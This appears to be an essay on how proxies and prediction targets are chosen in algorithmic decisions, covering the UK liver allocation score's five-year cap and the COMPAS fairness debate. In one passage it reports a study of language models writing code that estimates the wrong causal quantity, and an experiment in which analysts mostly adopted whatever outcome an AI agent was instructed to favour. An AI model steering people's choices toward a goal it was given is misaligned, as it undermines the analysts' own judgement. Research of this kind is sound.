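Other organisations deliberately choose what to predict. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can split one poor student's $20,000 scholarship into four discounts of $5,000 for richer students, who pay the remaining $15,000 a year themselves. Over four years it earns an extra $240,000. A critic of that scheme can object directly to the people who set the goal, whereas a critic of CarCorp would have to reconstruct months of small decisions about data.

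### How other teams choose, with and without language models

CarCorp is a single case, but its habits seem common. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they had picked target variables, and gave them an invented task to talk through. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, meaning that it captured what they cared about, but also easy to predict, simple, cheap and usable elsewhere.

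When these aims conflicted, interviewees often compromised on validity. One would drop a project if the model's AUC was below 0.7. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.) Nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity, which is much harder to measure with one number. Another interviewee set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease too difficult, and switched to kidney disease because the available blood markers predicted it better. Those markers were closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so the improvement may have meant little. The project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter in a clinic.

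In one clear exception, an interviewee abandoned an accurate model for finding patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic, but after building it the interviewee realised that the training data covered only people whom doctors had already thought ill enough to test. The study interviewed fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how often this happens.

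Analysts now also use language models for this work. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one well-defined mistake. To decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be in danger, a hotline worker needs to know what will happen to the child if nobody steps in. But the records include many children whose families were investigated and helped. A model trained on all these records may rate a child as low-risk because help worked for similar children, which could lead the worker not to help.

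Let X be what the agency knows about a child, Y the recorded outcome (another report within six months) and Y(0) the outcome if nobody intervenes. The worker needs

E[Y(0) | X]

but an ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever the agency did in the past. One remedy is to train only on the children whose cases nobody investigated. This works if the recorded facts account for why workers investigated some children and not others, and if there are uninvestigated children of every relevant kind.

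Zhang and Coston set up similar problems in health care and job training. They wrote seven versions of the request that gave different amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each of 11 models 30 times, producing 9,240 answers. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, graded the answers, and an author checked a sample by hand. The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity.

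| Models and request | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August 2026, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| August models, told in plain words how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, told the same | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models can clearly use the method, and they do when someone describes the situation. They did so well on job training without prompting, which may be because it is a textbook example in this branch of statistics. In 57 per cent of the unguided child-welfare answers, the newer models explained the problem and then wrote code that did not account for it. Most of those answers included a warning that the code would not estimate the risk without intervention, so an analyst who read the explanation carefully would have had a fair chance of catching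 the error.

It is less certain that analysts would act on it. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston's own health-care task also specified cost as the outcome, so the results cannot show whether a language model would have objected to Optum's target.

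### Checks on a proxy

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, which they call constructs. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it, and that computer scientists often miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

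The first thing to check is reliability, which means that the measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness based on pupils' test results. It is very hard to believe his teaching had changed that much.

A measure can also be stable but wrong. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven checks. They don't discuss CarCorp, but its cut-off is a convenient example.

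| Check | What it asks about a proxy | Applied to "a good lead has a credit score above 500" |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since dealers prefer higher scores |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it omits the car, the borrower's income and the differences between dealers |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already shown to be sound? | Compare it with dealers' decisions, where dealers share them |
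| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | See whether it tracks race more closely than ability to get a loan would explain |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went unused in building it? | See whether dealers who get these leads sell more cars |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | See whether dealers who get more good leads stay with CarCorp longer |
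| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Nobody below 500 reaches a dealer |

A team still has to judge whether the results are good enough, because they are a matter of degree. The checks can also mislead. A reoffending score based on arrests will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but that agreement doesn't show whether arrests are a good measure of crime. In the Optum experiment, the damaging evidence came from a test of predictive validity, which compared scores with illness.

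Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns one of the checks into a statistical test. Suppose a university uses a score to predict which applicants will thrive. Its staff can't observe thriving, but they can list acceptable stand-ins, such as grades and employment after graduation, and something the score must not be predicting, such as race. Let L be the error when the score, recalibrated for each outcome, predicts that outcome. The score passes if

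E[L for race] > E[L for outcome j], for every acceptable outcome j

or in other words, if it is worse at predicting race than at predicting any of the things it is supposed to predict. In Coston's admissions example, the score passed for gender but not for race. A failure to pass is inconclusive, because the test puts the burden of proof on the score and may not have enough data to clear a sound one. A pass has limits too. Optum's average scores told one very little about a patient's race, and the model was still unfair.

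### The case against predictive optimisation

These checks assume that a team can find a good enough target if it looks hard enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that it usually can. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction.

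They identified seven flaws by asking what could go wrong at each step of building and using such a system. They also went through 387 news stories, research papers, reports and data-science contests, and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. From these they picked eight that were in use, well documented and important in people's lives. Impact Pro is one, and others estimate the risk of child maltreatment, suicide or dropping out of college. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight systems.

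Two of the flaws concern the target. The recorded outcome is rarely what people care about, and people may change their behaviour to suit it. For example, a proposed American score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Someone whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive for people to look after their kidneys. Officials rejected the proposal partly for that reason.

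The predictions may also be weak. Models are often applied to people unlike those in their training data, and some life events are hard to predict. The health-software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a 2021 study measured 0.63.

Even a good prediction may not help anyone decide what to do. A college may correctly predict that a student will leave, but if she is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. Statistical corrections to a model do not address the causes of inequality between groups. A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves. In the Netherlands, a welfare-fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of them because of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge.

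Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. They provide 27 questions to help with this, two to five for each flaw. A developer has to justify what the system predicts, how the prediction should inform a decision, and how that decision serves the goal. They require less justification from a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday than from a court that detains people.

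The count of 56 out of 56 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For Velogica, a life-insurance score, all seven entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. The researchers blame this mostly on companies disclosing very little, which is plausible, but a lack of disclosure doesn't prove a flaw. The eight systems were also chosen for their importance, so they can't show how common the flaws are elsewhere. Since developers hold the data that would show whether their systems are flawed, the case for shifting the burden of proof to them is stronger than the case for presuming the flaws exist.

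### Somebody has to choose

A hospital with 5,000 patients and 50 places in a programme has to choose who gets them. A doctor who chooses by experience is also forecasting something, perhaps who will get sicker or who will turn up to appointments, but never has to say which. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can be inconsistent, expensive and biased, and that it doesn't require anyone to state a goal. Critics can at least test and correct a written target, which they can't do with a doctor's hunches. Researchers found the fault in Optum's model, for example, and largely repaired it by changing the label.

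This is a good argument for stating a target, but it doesn't show that any particular target is acceptable, or that prediction is the best way to choose. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery still depends on somebody's choice of standard, but it doesn't require anyone to claim they can distinguish the 50th patient from the 51st.

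*Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) treats introducing a predictive system as a change of policy, which should be judged against how the organisation would otherwise decide. To make that comparison, before building a filter to remove people with scores below 500, CarCorp would have needed to find out how many of them were already getting car loans through the company.

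## A liver allocation score that counted only five years

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, compared its options before changing how it allocates livers. In November 2013 it set up a working group to find a better way of choosing among adults on the waiting list. According to the policy now in force, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list.

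At the time, a donated liver went to the transplant centre for that part of the country, where doctors generally gave it to whoever seemed to need it most. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three principles instead: giving a liver to the person most likely to die without it (need), to the person who would live longest with it (utility), or to the person whose life it would lengthen the most (benefit). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall. The working group recommended benefit in November 2014.

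The National Liver Offering Scheme started on 20 March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's introductory web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists the expected results as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers from donors who die of brain injuries, about half of the total. For most adults, the Transplant Benefit Score determines who gets the first offer.

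### What the score calculates

The score is a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. One statistical model predicts survival after the operation, and another predicts survival on the waiting list. The original version used 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The variables include age, the type of liver disease and blood test results. A computer recalculates every eligible patient's score for each donor.

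Anyone who read that description would expect the score to favour the young, who have the most years to gain. But the calculation stops at five years. Let T₁ be the time a patient will live with the liver, and T₀ the time without it, both in years. The benefit that the scheme describes is

B = E[T₁] − E[T₀]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The benefit that it calculates is

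B₅ = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

where min(T₁, 5) is whichever is smaller, T₁ or 5. A patient who lives for another 40 years counts as living for five. (Some public explanations describe the score as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years. Published scores are in days, so it is really a count of how much of the five years a patient would live through.)

After writing *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues took up this case in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, which quotes the reason for the cap. Five years of data were readily available, but data for longer periods were not. CarCorp chose credit scores for much the same reason.

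A patient group had seen the problem by 2015, three years before the scheme began. It told the health service through official channels that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", because it leaves out most of the years they stand to gain. The group added that long waits especially harm people who have yet to build a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why nobody acted on the warning. They suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect was.

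### One liver and two patients

An invented example shows what the cap does. Suppose an available liver suits two people equally well. One is 30 and would live for three years without a transplant and 35 with one. The other is 62 and would live for one year without a transplant and 15 with one. Suppose also that these predictions are certain, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Years gained from the transplant (illustrative figures) | Patient of 30 | Patient of 62 | Who comes first |
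|---|---|---|---|
| Counting five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Patient of 62 |
| Counting ten years | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Patient of 62 |
| Counting the whole of life | 35 − 3 = 32 | 15 − 1 = 14 | Patient of 30 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime, but the capped score ranks the older one first. Both patients would outlive the five-year cap with a transplant, so the first number in each subtraction is 5, and their order depends only on how soon each would die without one. Ranking patients this way follows the principle of need, which the working group had considered but not chosen.

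A somewhat longer cap would not necessarily help. With these figures, the order changes only when the calculation covers more than 17 years. In practice it would probably change sooner, because some 62-year-old patients would die in the sixth or tenth year after a transplant. Still, using ten years of data instead of five might help younger patients less than they hope.

It also doesn't follow that the patient of 30 should get this liver. She has three years in which another may become available, while the man of 62 has one year. If a second liver arrives in time, giving him the first saves both, while giving it to her may save only her. This is a good argument for putting need first, but it is weaker if newly listed older patients keep overtaking her, or if she becomes too ill for the operation while she waits. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients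 deteriorate on the list, which puts the eventual transplant at risk, and that some die without one.

### What happened to younger patients

The BBC reported in 2023 that before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 could expect to wait 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the new scheme, that gap had grown to 156 days.

Waiting times alone can't show that the score was responsible, because younger patients might have been less ill. Researchers addressed this in a 2024 modelling study published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They calculated scores for 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, all ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, by combining the patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data. They measured severity with UKELD, the older British formula based on a handful of blood markers.

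| Median result | Patients aged 25 to 49 | Patients aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older group scored nearly twice as high. Almost all of that advantage comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups, compared with 26 days for predicted survival with a transplant.

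Narayanan and colleagues explain why the second prediction, survival after a transplant, has so little effect on the score. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival within that period is around four and a half years for almost every group. The British Liver Trust notes that doctors list only patients they expect to live at least five years after the operation, which presumably removes much of the variation before anyone calculates a score. In practice the new score measured little except need, although predicting survival after a transplant had been the main argument for replacing the old system.

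Older patients may well die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, so their greater need could justify some preference for them. But there is little data to support that prediction. NHS Blood and Transplant's statistical paper from November 2021, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reported few deaths beyond two years on the waiting list, because by then the vast majority of patients had received a transplant, died or left the list. As with the child-welfare hotline, records seldom show what happens to people when nobody intervenes. A younger patient's low score depends heavily on their predicted survival without a transplant in the third, fourth and fifth years, the years for which there is least evidence.

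The study also found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even though they were not ill enough to meet the minimum standard for listing. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, before they could expect one. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the study used for comparison, did not favour either age group.

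Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further in a Financial Times investigation in November 2023. Narayanan and colleagues quote him as saying that it is "impossible" for patients under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they are. That is probably too strong. Younger patients could still reach the top of the list, but it had become considerably harder. In a simulation of the score now in use, 37 of 96 patients aged 17 to 29 received livers, compared with 49 in reality.

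The newspaper's investigation followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been on the waiting list since July 2021. She found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web application that calculates the score, built by the Edinburgh surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how much her age counted against her.

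### Cancer patients who were predicted to live longer

The score had another fault besides the cap. Critics writing in *The Lancet* in March 2023 showed that its waiting-list model predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues write that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

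The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, each from its own set of records. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the records were younger, or healthier in other ways.

NHS Blood and Transplant had already noticed the shortage of livers for these patients. In a 2021 paper, it reported that people with liver cancer made up 21 per cent of the waiting list but received 12 per cent of the transplants. The statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score on 1,194 patient registrations and 559 donors. In the versions under serious consideration, they used survival curves based on published research instead of the unreliable estimates of survival without a transplant. In October 2022, the health service introduced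 a revised score that used only the statistically significant variables. The current policy lists 22 variables.

The revision did more for cancer patients and less for young patients. The table compares the waiting list with the actual transplants in 2018/19 and with those in the simulation that the statisticians recommended. The age shares are sums of the paper's narrower age bands.

| | Waiting list | Actual transplants | Revised score, simulated |
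|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 33% | 29% | 24% |
| 50 to 59 | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 38% | 45% |
| Liver cancer, any age | 21% | 12% | 15% |

The paper acknowledges that more livers would go to older patients, and explains that people with liver cancer tend to be older. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the simulation gave 16 more livers to cancer patients but 39 more to people aged 60 and over.

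When choosing among the simulations, the working group rejected versions that gave cancer patients too small or too large a share of the offers. The version it recommended produced about 5 per cent fewer years of life, by the paper's estimate, than a simulation of the existing scheme. The group therefore accepted fewer years of life in total so that cancer patients would get a fairer share of the offers. It could have set a similar limit for age, which is one of the remedies Narayanan and colleagues propose, but the paper doesn't discuss doing so.

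### The case for the scheme

The scheme's designers can point to fewer deaths. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, compared the scheme's first two years with the period before. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the date of listing improved, and survival after the operation was no worse. They concluded that it was "delivering on the scheme's objectives". Even the 2024 modelling study accepts that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across the age range. It is not obvious that letting older patients die on the list more often than younger ones is fairer than making younger patients wait.

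In their joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities critical of the scheme concede that fewer people have died while waiting and that nobody designed the scheme to equalise waiting times. This version of the works-as-designed defence is partly fair, because a longer wait does not by itself prove a fault when the purpose is to keep people alive. However, Allen and colleagues list better "equity of access" among the scheme's aims. Equal access need not mean equal waiting, but the health service can't answer a complaint about access by saying that the scheme was only ever about survival.

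The longer record is also less impressive than the first two years. Since 2018, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has varied between 6 and 12 per cent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Before the scheme it was 10 or 11 per cent. The pandemic, which temporarily closed several transplant centres, makes the later years hard to interpret. The scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one on the day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved are due to that change or to a better measure of need, not to the prediction of benefit.

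Olive McGowan, the organisation's chief nurse, defended the scheme to the BBC, saying it must prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". Her description fits what the score does better than its name. By that description, the scheme has largely achieved one of its two aims, reducing deaths on the list. Nobody can tell from a five-year score whether it also achieves the other, getting the most years of life from each liver, and the preference for older patients gives some reason to doubt that it does.

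Other defenders replied to the critics in *The Lancet*. A reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the letters. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Qu and Schmelzle objected that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The first reply may explain why cancer patients on the list survived longer on average, but not why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen the predicted survival. The second is a useful reminder that the alternative was also a flawed formula. The reader similarly noted that the old British system also ranked patients by a statistical rule.

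Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that the health service constantly monitors the algorithm and can change it, but that any adjustment in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". That is true while livers are scarce, but it was equally true of the adjustment the health service made for cancer.

### What survival leaves out

Narayanan and colleagues are less critical of this system than their earlier paper might suggest. They acknowledge that health is more predictable than crime, that somebody has to choose quickly among many patients with good claims, and that the developers were public servants trying to save lives. Their broader objection is that a predictive score favours whatever can be added up, such as years of life, and that the public never agreed to choose patients that way.

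Heaton and Trivedi both mention that many younger patients were born with liver disease or developed it early, whereas older patients more often became ill through drinking or other habits. Many people would give that difference some weight, but a committee would then have to decide how many points a drinker should lose, and few people would want to make that decision. Counting years avoids the decision but leaves open whether the cause of a patient's illness should matter.

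Quality of life is almost as hard to measure, although people agree about it more easily. Some patients have an itch so severe that they can't sleep or work, although they are in no immediate danger of dying. The charities' response includes accounts from people who waited for years in this condition, and from one who had planned to end their life. The scheme makes an exception for some of these patients, so its designers evidently knew that predicted survival misses some kinds of need. A computer randomly sends 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage to a separate list for "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, and ranks the patients on that list by waiting time.

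Doctors can also help through livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which go to a local centre that picks the patient itself. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls this route a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. But such livers are about twice as likely to fail, according to the allocation policy. A younger patient whom the score passes over may get a transplant sooner by accepting a riskier organ.

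### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant spent much of 2025 reviewing the scheme. According to the British Liver Trust, the review covered the scheme's overall goals and whether they met patients' needs, so the choice of objective was open to question as well as the details of the formula. The charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation, for years gained beyond the fifth to carry more weight, and for quality of life to count.

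The draft recommendations of September 2025 went a long way towards meeting them, according to PSC Support. They include:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical information than UKELD provides
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
- clearer objectives for the scheme
- an appeals process for patients who dispute their priority, to begin immediately
- a calculator with which patients and doctors can work out a score

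Basing the score openly on need would bring its stated objective closer to what it has mostly measured all along. That change alone would not help the young, because age also predicts who will die soon, so the recommendation on age matters just as much. Deleting age from the inputs would be crude, and Narayanan and colleagues dislike the idea, although they admit it is easier to defend to the public. The word "unadjusted" allows better options, such as keeping age in the prediction but limiting its effect on the ranking.

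An appeals process would fill a gap. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a panel that considers patients who fall outside the standard criteria for a transplant. Patients already on the list, like Sarah Meredith, have a different complaint, that the score keeps putting them behind other people.

Progress since then has been slow. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe, one of the critics who reported the cancer fault in *The Lancet*, also worked on the 2024 study of age. Around the same time, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians wrote that they were helping to evaluate and implement "any required changes". In June 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*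 still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

PSC Support has reason to worry about the pace of change. The review noted that earlier changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after advisers to the organisation that runs it had agreed to them. Yet on 2 December 2026 the same organisation announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week, after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports. The liver proposals will take more work because they require a new calculation, computer systems that can run it, and a way to measure quality of life on the waiting list, for which the review found no well-tested method.

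## A reoffending score that was fair by the vendor's measure

Northpointe, an American software company now called Equivant, had a better defence than Optum. Optum said its model was accurate, while Northpointe could say that its score was fair to Black and White defendants by a recognised statistical measure, and the figures supported this claim.

The score comes from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Northpointe developed COMPAS in the late 1990s to help staff plan and manage the cases of people already in the correctional system, not to help judges sentence them. Courts adopted it anyway. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending,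 of violence and of missing a court date. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input. Broward used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, while courts elsewhere have used such scores in decisions about bond, sentencing or parole.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that the main score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". Nobody has a record of every offence, so in practice the target is a new arrest that leads to a charge, whether the crime is petty or serious. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old arrested after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. If an arrest like hers happened within the two years, it would count as much as one for armed robbery.

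### What the reporters counted

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records. To compare errors, they used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up and counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

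| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Of those with no new arrest, how many had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those with a new arrest, how many had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, how many had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

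The third row gives the false positive rate and the fourth the false negative rate. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a higher-risk score. Among defendants who did reoffend, White defendants were more likely to have received a lower-risk score.

When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for White defendants, so the gap doesn't depend on the lower bar for "higher risk" that some critics objected to. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

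The score was not very accurate for anybody. It classified about 65 per cent of defendants correctly, roughly the same as people with no training in criminal justice. Of those it marked as a higher risk for violence, only one in five was later charged with a violent crime.

### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe's researchers pointed to the last row of the table. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the White ones had a new arrest, so the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, a property called predictive parity. A separate group of researchers found that each score from 1 to 10 carried the same chance of rearrest for both races, which is called calibration. The small differences in Broward were in the opposite direction to the alleged bias, since Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than White defendants at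 each level of risk. Optum's score had also been calibrated, but for cost, which its critics thought was the wrong thing to predict.

Both sides were right, and they used the same figures. The reporters started from what defendants went on to do and looked back at their scores, while Northpointe started from the scores and looked at what defendants did next. A judge at a bail hearing is in Northpointe's position, because she knows a defendant's score but not what he will do. A defendant who does not intend to commit a crime has more reason to care about how likely the software is to mark someone like him as dangerous, which is what the reporters examined.

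### Why one score could not pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the two results are connected by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to have a new arrest. People with a higher-risk score are flagged, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to have a new arrest. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged, and FPR is the false positive rate.

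The identity follows from counting. A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group is correctly flagged. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who could be wrongly flagged, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups of 1,200 defendants differ only in their base rates. In both, 60 per cent of the flags are right (PPV = 0.6) and the score misses 35 per cent of the people who will have a new arrest (FNR = 0.35).

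| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 600 | 480 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 390 | 312 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 650 | 520 |
| Wrong flags | 260 | 208 |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 260 ÷ 600 = 43% | 208 ÷ 720 = 29% |

More people in the first group are arrested again, so at the same PPV the group gets more wrong flags as well as more correct ones, and the wrong flags are spread over fewer people who are not arrested again. One could set the score so that both groups had a false positive rate of 36 per cent and still missed 35 per cent of new arrests. But then a flag would be right 64 per cent of the time in the first group and 55 per cent in the second, and the score would fail Northpointe's test.

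In Broward the base rates were 51 and 39 per cent, so any score with equal PPVs would have produced some imbalance, though not necessarily the one COMPAS produced. The gap in false positive rates was 21 percentage points, against 14 in the example, partly because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, at an equal PPV, would mean missing about 70 per cent of those who had a new arrest, which few courts would accept. But if the PPVs may differ by even a few points, a wide range of error rates becomes possible. The identity rules out exact equality on every measure, but it does not justify never looking for a better compromise.

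Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without assuming any cut-off. They set three conditions:

- within each group, of the people given a probability of, say, 30 per cent, 30 per cent have a new arrest
- people who will have no new arrest get the same average score in both groups
- people who will have one get the same average score in both groups

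They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The reasoning can be put briefly. Let x be the average score of the people who will have a new arrest and y the average score of those who will not. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates have to be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, with y = 0 and x = 1, where everyone who will have a new arrest scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, so replacing the software with a panel of thoughtful judges would not avoid the conflict.

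### Which measure does a bail hearing need?

Northpointe had met a defensible specification. Whether it was the right one for bail or sentencing depends on the purpose of those decisions, which the theorem does not address.

The practical argument for calibration is strong. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of rearrest for one race and 45 per cent for the other, a judge would have a reason to look at the defendant's race as well as the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument that calibration is necessary for fairness because without it the same score is different evidence about different people. Another argument concerns public safety. Equalising the error rates would usually require a different cut-off for each race, so a court would detain some people while releasing others with a higher chance of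 a new arrest.

But calibration is a weak test of fairness. A program that gave every Black defendant in Broward a 51 per cent risk and every White defendant 39 per cent would be perfectly calibrated by race, but few people would call it fair. A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups but not for another. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48 per cent of the women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward did not use. The score as Broward used it was therefore fair between Black and White defendants by the vendor's kind of measure, but not between men and women.

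The case for equal error rates starts from the people who bear the errors. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, the people in the higher-scoring group who will not reoffend "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." Chouldechova worked out what this costs them if a court gives a longer penalty, t_max, to everyone above the cut-off and a shorter one, t_min, to everyone below. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups is

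(t_max − t_min) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If Broward had held each higher-risk defendant for 30 days and released the rest immediately, Black defendants who were not arrested again would have spent about six more days in jail, on average, than White ones.

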